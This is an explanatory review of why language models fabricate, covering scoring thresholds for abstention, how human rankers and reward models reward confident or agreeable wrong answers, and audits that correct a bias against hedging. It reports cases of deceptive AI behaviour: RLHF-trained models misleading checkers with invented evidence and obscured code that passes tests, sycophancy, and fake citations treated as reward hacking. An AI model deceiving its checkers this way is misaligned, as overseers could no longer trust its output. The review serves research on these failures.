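A model may invent a citation because it cannot retrieve the real one, or because its training rewarded it for not abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that earlier accounts name both causes but do not separate them. It tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model's ability is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

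Other researchers argue that better incentives cannot solve the problem, because some false statements are inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof that lists models and questions in order. It defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. But the proof counts every mismatch as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Another proof in the paper, about predicting whether a computer program will ever stop, lets the model answer only yes or no. These results show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't rule out a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the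 same point in reply to claims of inevitability.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a language model has no knowledge of its own ignorance. In their view, the low probability it gives a word reflects how rare the pattern is in its training text, not doubt about a fact, and a trained "I don't know" is just another pattern. If so, a penalty used in ethics tuning could make a model abstain more often without making it abstain on the right questions. They instead recommend an outside check that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that their check prevented all false answers in their tests.

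Part of this dispute is empirical. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' replies and internal activity helped to predict whether their answers were right. Such a signal is useful if it is stronger when the model is right than when it is wrong, even if it does not amount to self-knowledge. Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing about the limits of penalties, because a penalty cannot help a model choose which answers to withhold if the model has no such signal. An outside check is also limited, since it can confirm only what its store of facts covers.

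Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a commercial objection. It argues that users would probably abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing. The evidence about users is thin, an anecdote about people paying less attention to air-quality displays that flagged uncertainty. Methods like the consistency check do take more computing, since it needs two answers and a comparison, but the article accepts that the extra computing is worthwhile in areas such as medical diagnosis and financial trading.

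### From penalty to confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the error penalty (not the multiplier that Dai and colleagues adjusted in Safe RLHF). If the chance of being right is q, the average score for answering is:

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, use this formula to find the point at which answering becomes worthwhile. The average is above zero, the score for abstaining, when:

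q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 therefore gives a confidence threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 3 gives 0.75. A developer who wants a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. A threshold of 0.95 needs 19, and 0.99 needs 99. (The 2025 version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

The threshold is the lowest confidence at which answering scores at least as well on average as abstaining, so a model that follows it perfectly will usually be right more often than the threshold requires. But the threshold applies to q, the true chance of being right, and a model can act only on its estimate of q. Suppose the penalty is 9 and a model answers whenever its estimate is 95 per cent, but only 70 per cent of those answers are right. It averages 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2 points per answer, so it would have scored higher by abstaining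 every time.

Kalai and colleagues found overconfidence of this kind in all four models they tested: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the consistency check, each scored below zero on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question included the scoring rule. A higher penalty helps only if the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. If it cannot, its best policy may be to abstain every time, and training can collapse into that policy.

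### The cost of abstaining

Scoring an abstention as zero treats silence as harmless, which is often false. For example, if a toddler has just swallowed some tablets and a parent asks whether to make the child vomit, a wrong answer could injure the child, but so could a delay.

Let c be the cost of abstaining, so that "I don't know" scores −c. Answering now pays when (1 + λ)q − λ is greater than −c, which gives:

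q > (λ − c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9 (λ = 9), and abstaining loses none (c = 0). The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.9. If abstaining loses 4 points (c = 4), this threshold falls to 0.5. A model with a 70 per cent chance of being right would then average −2 points by answering and score −4 by abstaining, so answering is less harmful. If abstaining is as harmful as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the model should always give its best guess.

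High stakes therefore do not determine how cautious a model should be. They can increase the harm of a wrong answer, the harm of silence and the benefit of a right answer together. If all three become ten times as large, a right answer scores 10, a wrong one −90 and an abstention −40. The threshold is still (90 − 40) / (10 + 90) = 0.5.

The right threshold for answering depends on how these quantities compare. A patient about to start methotrexate can usually wait until morning and ask a pharmacist, so abstaining does little harm and the threshold should be high. The parent's question is just as serious but cannot wait, so abstaining does more harm and the threshold should be lower.

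The harm from abstaining, c, also depends on what the model says when it abstains. "I don't know, but call a poison centre now" is much more useful than "I don't know". If the referral reduces c from 4 to 1, the threshold for answering rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the model can be more cautious. This works only if the user can act on the advice. A high threshold without a useful referral leads to omission, which some tests of medical advice now measure.

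The formula also gives every wrong answer the same penalty, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out the size of an error. Suppose 95 of every 100 answers a model gives about methotrexate are right. If the other five are slightly wrong weekly doses, each with a penalty of 1, the average score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If four are slightly wrong and one is an instruction to take the drug every day, with a penalty of 1,000, the average is 0.95 − 0.04 − 10 = −9.09. The model is right equally often in both cases, but it should answer in the first and abstain in the second, unless abstaining would do even more harm.

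### What rankings leave out

An ordinary ranking does not record any of these quantities, and neither does OpenAI's published order of outcomes, which Kalai and colleagues call vague. The rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer determine the threshold:

threshold = [r(abstain) − r(wrong)] / [r(right) − r(wrong)]

Ranking the three in that order guarantees only that this fraction lies between 0 and 1. So rewards that fit the order could produce either a reckless model or a very cautious one.

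A reward model trained on rankings fills in the missing sizes with agreement among rankers. Turned around, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the reward gap as the log-odds of being preferred:

r(A) − r(B) = log[P(A beats B) / (1 − P(A beats B))]

In a hypothetical example, two faulty answers are each compared with a good one. The first is correct but clumsy and loses 90 per cent of its comparisons, so its reward is log 9, or about 2.2, lower than the good answer's. The second contains a lethal error that only 60 per cent of rankers notice. The other 40 per cent prefer it, perhaps because it sounds more confident, so its reward is only log 1.5, or about 0.4, lower. The reward model penalizes clumsiness more than five times as heavily as the lethal error. Even if the rankers who missed the error chose at random, the lethal answer would lose 80 per cent of its comparisons and its reward would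 be about 1.4 lower, which is still a smaller penalty than the one for clumsiness.

Expert rankers would reduce this problem but not remove it. If 99 per cent of pharmacists rejected the lethal answer, the gap would grow to 4.6, the same as for any harmless slip that 99 per cent of rankers rejected. If every ranker agreed, the formula would give an infinite gap. The size of the gap the reward model learned would then depend on details of its training, not on the harm.

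The effect on abstention can be large. Suppose, again only for illustration, that rankers prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 95 per cent of the time and prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The two reward gaps are 2.9 and 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4 / (2.9 + 0.4), or about 0.12. If the chat model optimized only these rewards, it would gain by guessing whenever it had more than a 12 per cent chance of being right, even though rankers usually prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

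Raising the threshold to 0.9 without changing how much rankers like right answers would require a second gap of about 26. All but a few rankers in a trillion would then have to put "I don't know" above the wrong answer. A developer who wants that much caution has to set the size of the penalty another way, such as with severity weights or rubric points.

### From theory to training

Even if a developer specifies the size of a penalty, the training algorithm can remove its effect. He and colleagues found this when they studied Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method that stated a confidence target in each question and set the penalty to match. Models trained this way behaved almost the same whatever the target was.

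The method used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which generates several answers to each question, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In groups with only two different scores, this division removes the size of the penalty but keeps the order of the answers, as a ranking does. For example, if six of eight answers are abstentions and two are wrong, each wrong answer gets an adjusted score of −1.73, whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

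He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties as training went on. The resulting four-billion-parameter model did respond to stated targets. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its abstention rate across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which was still below the 0.9 target.

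Mathematics can show which behaviour a set of scores favours, but not whether training will produce that behaviour or what values λ and c should have. Kalai and colleagues considered basing penalties on real-world harm but judged this impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A test can avoid this difficulty by stating a target in the question. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely state one, so the developer of a medical or legal chatbot still has to choose one. Only studies of rankers can establish whether 60 per cent of them would notice a lethal error, or nearly all.

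## Studies of what human rankers reward

Several researchers have compared what people prefer with what is true or safe, but no one has measured exactly how many rankers would notice a lethal error. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is a large comparison in medicine. It uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where at least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries judged answers by 13 language models. The clinicians saw two answers to a medical question, without knowing which models wrote them, and chose the better one. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 meant that the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

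### Clinicians' choices and their own safety ratings

From 26,804 choices, Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which ranked first by preference but failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings. They contrast it with a "more conservative" model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed in 7.2 per cent. Gemini ranked second, so the clinicians liked it nearly as much. Near the bottom of the ranking, Llama 3.3 70B failed in 6.8 per cent of ratings and GPT-4o in 15.7 per cent.

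A chart in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the scores and failure rates listed for twelve of the models give about −0.06, or almost no relationship. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the models did not answer the same questions. Some models had to read electrocardiograms, where 89.9 per cent of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5 per cent in endocrinology. A model given more electrocardiograms would look more dangerous for that reason alone.

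The better evidence comes from 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and rated both. The middle two columns below follow from the rates that Elhassan and colleagues report:

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
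| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Clinicians rarely preferred an answer that they considered more harmful. When they rated two answers differently for harmlessness, they chose the safer one about 93 per cent of the time. The figure for accuracy was about 97 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the ties, noting that in 19.8 per cent of comparisons the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. But a tie may mean that both answers were safe, in which case the clinician had to choose on other grounds.

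These results are more favourable to rankings than the paper's title suggests, but they have a serious limit. A clinician who did not know that patients take methotrexate weekly could prefer the answer recommending a daily dose and also rate it as accurate, so the two judgements would agree even though both were wrong. A ranker who likes an answer overall may also rate it as safer. Someone else would have to check the answers independently to detect either problem.

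Elhassan and colleagues then tested which features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features do not help and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave a value of 0.551, length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. The researchers call the second group "surface" features and say that they outweighed safety. But the difference is small, the two groups overlap heavily, and completeness can affect safety, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning.

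Length is a more plausible cause for concern. The preferred answers tended to be longer. Among shorter answers, models that ranked higher by preference also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers the correlation was 0.01. Clinicians may find errors harder to spot in long answers, although longer answers may also have come from harder cases.

Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's choice whenever the same clinician had rated the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. A developer could do the same to training data, but would have to collect ratings with every choice. This would change at most about 6 per cent of the choices and would not catch errors that the clinician missed.

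### Confident and uncertain wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had earlier compared rankers with independent checks. They asked language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who are people paid by the task through an online platform, then marked errors in the answers. The researchers checked a subset themselves, about 60 answers in each style. Excluding answers that refused the request, these shares contained factual errors:

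| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers counted the most errors in the assertive answers, but the crowdworkers found the fewest errors there. The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and their sample was small, but the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large to dismiss easily.

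In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues looked at how ten kinds of error affected overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. They also showed workers some answers to the wrong question, which the workers marked as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. This kind of spillover could affect the clinicians' ratings on MOOVE.

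Rankers might also mark down uncertain wording directly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this in four public preference datasets, one of them labelled synthetic, by counting phrases that express certainty or doubt. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, rankers chose uncertain wording 8 per cent less often than certain wording and 9 per cent less often than plain statements. They also chose plain statements 9 per cent more often than emphatic ones, so they did not favour certainty as such.

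This bias is small, and rankers were not necessarily wrong to have it. Models may use phrases such as "I think" more often when their answers are poor, and the comparison did not hold accuracy constant. The bias matters mainly because a reward model can turn a slight preference into a much stronger penalty.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) makes the stronger claim that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty, and that RLHF therefore teaches models to fabricate with confidence. His essay contains no new data. Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters penalized refusals gives him some support, but those were refusals of reasonable requests that the model should have attempted, which differ from an honest "I don't know" when the model lacks the answer.

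Newer evidence from clinicians does not show a strong dislike of caution. In the MOOVE comparisons, refusing to answer and advising the user to seek urgent or specialist care barely predicted clinicians' choices (pseudo-R² = 0.0002). But such responses were rare, so the clinicians had few chances to reward or penalize them. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians preferred longer and clearer answers, which fits the broader warning about presentation, but did not vary assertiveness while keeping the content fixed. The effect that Hosking and colleagues measured in crowdworkers may therefore be weaker or stronger in specialists.

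### Agreement with the user

A ranker may also prefer an answer because it is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and used these comparisons to predict the workers' choices.

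Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer workers in this dataset preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Rewarding both agreement and truth becomes a problem only when the user is mistaken.

Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained the mistake, and an answer that argued persuasively for the misconception. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. To make the test difficult, the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest.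 The workers did not hold the misconceptions, so a user who did might be more likely to prefer the agreeable answer.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) pointed out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is often right, because correct claims should be confirmed. They therefore had a language model judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In a validation test, the model matched the majority human label on 92 per cent of 299 items.

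They compared three datasets. The Anthropic one, called HH-RLHF, is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. Chatbot Arena collects votes from visitors to a website who compare answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment collects choices from people in five countries and aims to represent diverse values. In the table, the gap is how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

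| Dataset | Overall gap | Low-stakes claims | High-stakes claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 12.5 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 7.8 | 16.3 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The results confirm that rankers reward agreement in some preference datasets, but the effect is modest and often comes from cases where the user's claim is valid. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where rankers slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

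The high-stakes column matters most for ethics tuning. Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF favoured agreement much less when the stakes were high, while Chatbot Arena voters favoured it about twice as much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of rankers may explain such differences, but the prompts and answers also differed. Developers who train on public votes can't assume that people become more careful when a question is serious.

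### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

The studies above examined fixed sets of answers. During RLHF the answers change, and the model may learn to exploit whatever its rankers overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to check answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words). Each answer came with an argument for it, and readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to check each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

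Training made people accept the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was hardly more correct. The clearest result concerns wrong answers. These are the shares that people accepted as right:

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of answers and arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
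| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so laziness does not explain the increase in errors. Depending on the experiment, 71 to 90 per cent of participants made more errors with the trained model, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people either.

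The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. At first, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, they were more convincing and included made-up statistics, and the model's arguments were more consistent. The programming model learned to write harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people usually tried. The researchers did not ask either model for deception or design the rewards to encourage it.

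The programming reward imitated how people check code and did not use human rankings. Wen and colleagues also used 2023 models with about seven billion parameters, and neither task concerned dangerous advice. The preference for longer answers on MOOVE is consistent with their explanation, since a model could exploit it, but Elhassan and colleagues did not compare models before and after training. It is therefore still unclear whether RLHF has the same effect on current, much stronger models.

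For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their output was correct. Those models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward caused the problem and that more reliable judgements would help.

### How often specialists agree

Specialists often disagree with one another, although using them is an obvious way to get more reliable judgements. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. InstructGPT's contractors, most of them not specialists, agreed on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The tasks were very different, but there is no reason in these figures to expect expertise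 alone to remove disagreement.

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.43 overall for the research reports, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.37 for daily life. Experts seem to agree more on topics where they can check facts, though even in law they were far from unanimous.

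Lawyers showed similar disagreement in *JudgmentBench*, which used 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged it. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 per cent of the time.

The lawyers did better with rankings than with rubrics. In direct comparisons, they chose the output the researchers intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time, while their rubric scores put it ahead 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes. This is evidence against simply replacing rankings with rubrics in specialist fields.

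The intended quality levels, however, differed in traits such as depth, precision and completeness. The researchers did not plant false citations and count how many the lawyers caught. Better outputs were also usually longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the better ones, they estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Longer legal work may be better, but a preference for length could also reward a confident essay that relies on a nonexistent case.

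How much specialists agree depends on what they are judging. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians assessed 300 answers that doctors, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written to real patients' questions. When the physicians rated whole answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for correctness and 0.71 for relevance, but only 0.24 for whether the answer communicated risks. To judge risk communication, a physician has to think of missing warnings, which is harder than checking the statements in the answer. Rankers may therefore penalize a false dose more consistently than a missing warning.

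*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports that pooling physicians' ratings resolved most labels of whether an answer was correct. Pooling helps when individuals make different mistakes, but not when most of them share the same gap in knowledge.

### The time and money needed to check an answer

Physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer of about a hundred words. The researchers paid them $25 an hour, or about $1.70 an answer. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At that rate, the same four minutes would cost about $33. In *JudgmentBench*, the researchers valued the lawyers' time at $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or about $16 a judgement, although some lawyers worked without pay.

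Crowdworkers are cheaper and have less time. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for scoring the quality of two answers and 60 pence for checking both for errors, and the median worker earned just over £13 an hour. At that rate, an error check would have taken a little under three minutes, though it covered several kinds of fault and was supposed to include looking up facts. A worker who spent ten minutes tracing a citation would have earned much less per hour.

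Paying rankers by the task rewards quick judgements, and tone, length and layout are the easiest things to judge quickly. Wen and colleagues note that developers often collect feedback from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on an answer. In that time, a user can easily miss a made-up court case or a plausible but fatal drug dose.

### Would better working conditions fix the problem?

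A developer could reply that these faults come from how researchers and companies run the ranking, and that clearer instructions, more time, access to sources or help from AI would remove them. Evidence supports some of these remedies.

Instructions influence judgements. Hosking and colleagues compared people who only scored overall quality with people who first checked for specific errors, and the second group's scores followed the errors more closely. But the workers who missed most of the errors in assertive answers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Telling people to verify claims is evidently not enough if they lack the time or incentive.

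Changing the task itself had a clearer effect. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate some answers sentence by sentence, the raters' agreement on correctness (kappa) rose from 0.74 to about 0.9. The change also removed what looked like a penalty for brevity. When physicians rated whole answers, the short doctor-written ones scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated sentences, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93.

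Part of that improvement may have come from ignoring omissions, since a short reply can leave out something important even if every sentence in it is correct. Kappa for relevance fell to about 0.3 under the sentence method, and the effect on communicating risks was unclear. A developer might therefore ask specialists to check facts sentence by sentence and look for missing warnings in the answer as a whole.

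The sentence method took 460 seconds per answer, nearly twice as long as rating the whole answer. Checking three sentences instead of six gave similar results and took about as long as rating the whole answer. Checking fewer sentences is risky for high-stakes advice, because a lethal error may be in a sentence that nobody checks.

The evidence that giving rankers more time helps on its own is weaker. In one of Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, the reward model imitated judgements from people who had worked without a time limit, yet readers still accepted far more wrong answers after the language model was trained with it. Those readers had three minutes, and the researchers did not test how many errors they would have caught with longer.

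Readers in those experiments were still misled with the passage in front of them, as were programmers who could run the code. The trained reading model sometimes supported a wrong answer with selective but real quotations from the passage, so even a reader who checked them could be misled. Access to sources probably helps more with a drug dose, which a pharmacist can quickly look up, than with a legal argument, which may require reading several decisions in full.

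AI assistance could save some of that time. Wen and colleagues list several forms, including models that criticize an answer, generate tests for a program or debate each other in front of a human judge. They note that most research on these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which rankers most need help with.

More of the medical evidence concerns AI judges that replace specialists. Bologna and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 per cent of the time. In one of them, the AI judge agreed with at least one expert in 83 per cent of cases but with the majority in only 51 per cent.

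*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating an AI judge separately on each criterion, because a judge that recognizes a complete answer may still be poor at assessing safety or uncertainty. Agreement with clinicians, like the clinicians' agreement with themselves on MOOVE, also doesn't show that a rating is correct, since an AI judge and a clinician can agree perfectly when both have the same wrong dose.

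## Audits of reward models

Researchers audit a reward model by giving it answers that differ in only one respect and comparing the scores. They can test, for example, whether the model gives higher scores to the assertive wording that some rankers prefer.

### How an audit works

To test for a bias against hedging, researchers keep the content of an answer fixed and change only the wording. For the methotrexate question, this could give four answers:

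- Right and direct: "The dose is 7.5 mg once a week."
- Right but hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the dose is 7.5 mg once a week."
- Wrong but hedged: "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the dose is 7.5 mg every day."
- Wrong and direct: "The dose is 7.5 mg every day."

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, argue that a sound reward model should score them in that order:

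r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong)

This order of outcomes matches the one OpenAI published, apart from abstentions. It applies only to questions where the reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Neither order sets a minimum gap between the scores.

A slightly lower score for a hedged correct answer than for a direct correct one is acceptable in a reward model. The serious failure is scoring a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one, because hedging then lowers the score more than being wrong does.

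### The preference for direct wrong answers

Fein and colleagues audited five publicly available reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including one that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how often reward models score the better answer higher. The fourth comes from AllenAI, a research institute, and the fifth is an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa. The audit questions covered general knowledge, school mathematics, 57 academic subjects and a mix of reasoning tasks.

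All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. The first two columns of figures show how often the hedged version scored higher, averaged over the four tests. The last two show how many percentage points accuracy fell when the researchers hedged the right answer but not the wrong one. The corrected figures come from a method described below.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored higher | Corrected | Fall in accuracy | Corrected |
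|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. In school mathematics, the leading Skywork model scored a hedged right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time, so a chat model trained on those scores would usually get a higher reward for the direct wrong answer.

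The bias also varied by subject. The AllenAI model preferred the hedged version of wrong answers 63 per cent of the time in general knowledge, but only 6 per cent in school mathematics. A developer of a medical chatbot would therefore need to run the audit on medical questions. Fein and colleagues did not vary how much harm a wrong answer would do, so their results do not show whether reward models penalize an answer that recommends a fatal dose more than one that gets a date wrong.

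### Removing the signal for hedging

A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations. Its last step multiplies them by fixed weights and adds them up to give the reward. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and subtracted the second average from the first. After scaling, this gave a direction, p, that points from direct wording towards hedged wording. They then removed that direction from the activations, h, of each new answer:

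corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets what fraction of that component to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, hedging with a weight of −1 and correctness with a weight of 2. A hedged right answer with activations (3, 2) scores 1, and a direct wrong answer with activations (0, 1) scores 2. With the hedging activation set to zero, they score 4 and 2, so the right answer ranks higher.

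The correction removed nearly all of the fall in accuracy, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent. It worked less well on pairs of wrong answers, where the corrected models preferred the hedged version only 46 to 70 per cent of the time. Removing the signal stops a reward model from penalizing hedges but does not train it to prefer them when an answer is wrong.

The corrected models became better at distinguishing useful hedges from needless ones. Fein and colleagues compared direct and hedged versions of right answers, separating the questions that each reward model had ranked correctly from those it had not. On the correctly ranked questions, the four newer models scored the direct version higher 95 to 99 per cent of the time before the correction and 63 to 72 per cent afterwards. On the others, the range fell from 74–94 per cent to 33–48 per cent. The corrected models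 therefore scored hedged answers higher more often on questions they had not ranked correctly, but they also did so needlessly on about a third of the questions they had.

Removing the whole signal can also discard useful information. In another experiment, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork Qwen model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork Llama model. With α = 0.5, the Llama model's correlation hardly changed. A developer would have to choose α separately for each reward model.

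### Rewarding high stated confidence

In a similar, earlier audit, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to answers from the original RewardBench. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even if the dataset marked the answer as the worse of its pair.

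*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the AI judges it tested were also biased against uncertain wording, although the wording had less effect on larger models.

Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias during RLHF. Their first method, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on ranked pairs, with high and low confidence scores added to both answers:

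loss = −log σ(r(preferred, high) − r(preferred, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred answers, and the second to favour low confidence on rejected ones.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence statement from an answer, scores the rest, and then adjusts the score:

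reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If m is 2, an answer that scores 3 gets 3.8 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with a stated confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 0.9 confidence and 1.8 at 0.1.

Neither method checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats preferred answers as right, and PPO-C treats answers that score above average as right. If rankers prefer the invented methotrexate answer and the reward model scores it above average, either method would reward the chat model for expressing more certainty in it.

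The table gives results on two of the six tests for Llama 3 8B answering without first writing out its reasoning. AUC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 0.58 |
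| | PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 0.56 |
| | PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 0.58 |
| Professional knowledge | Ordinary RLHF | 50.5% | 40.8 points | 0.49 |
| | PPO-M | 50.2% | 38.5 points | 0.49 |
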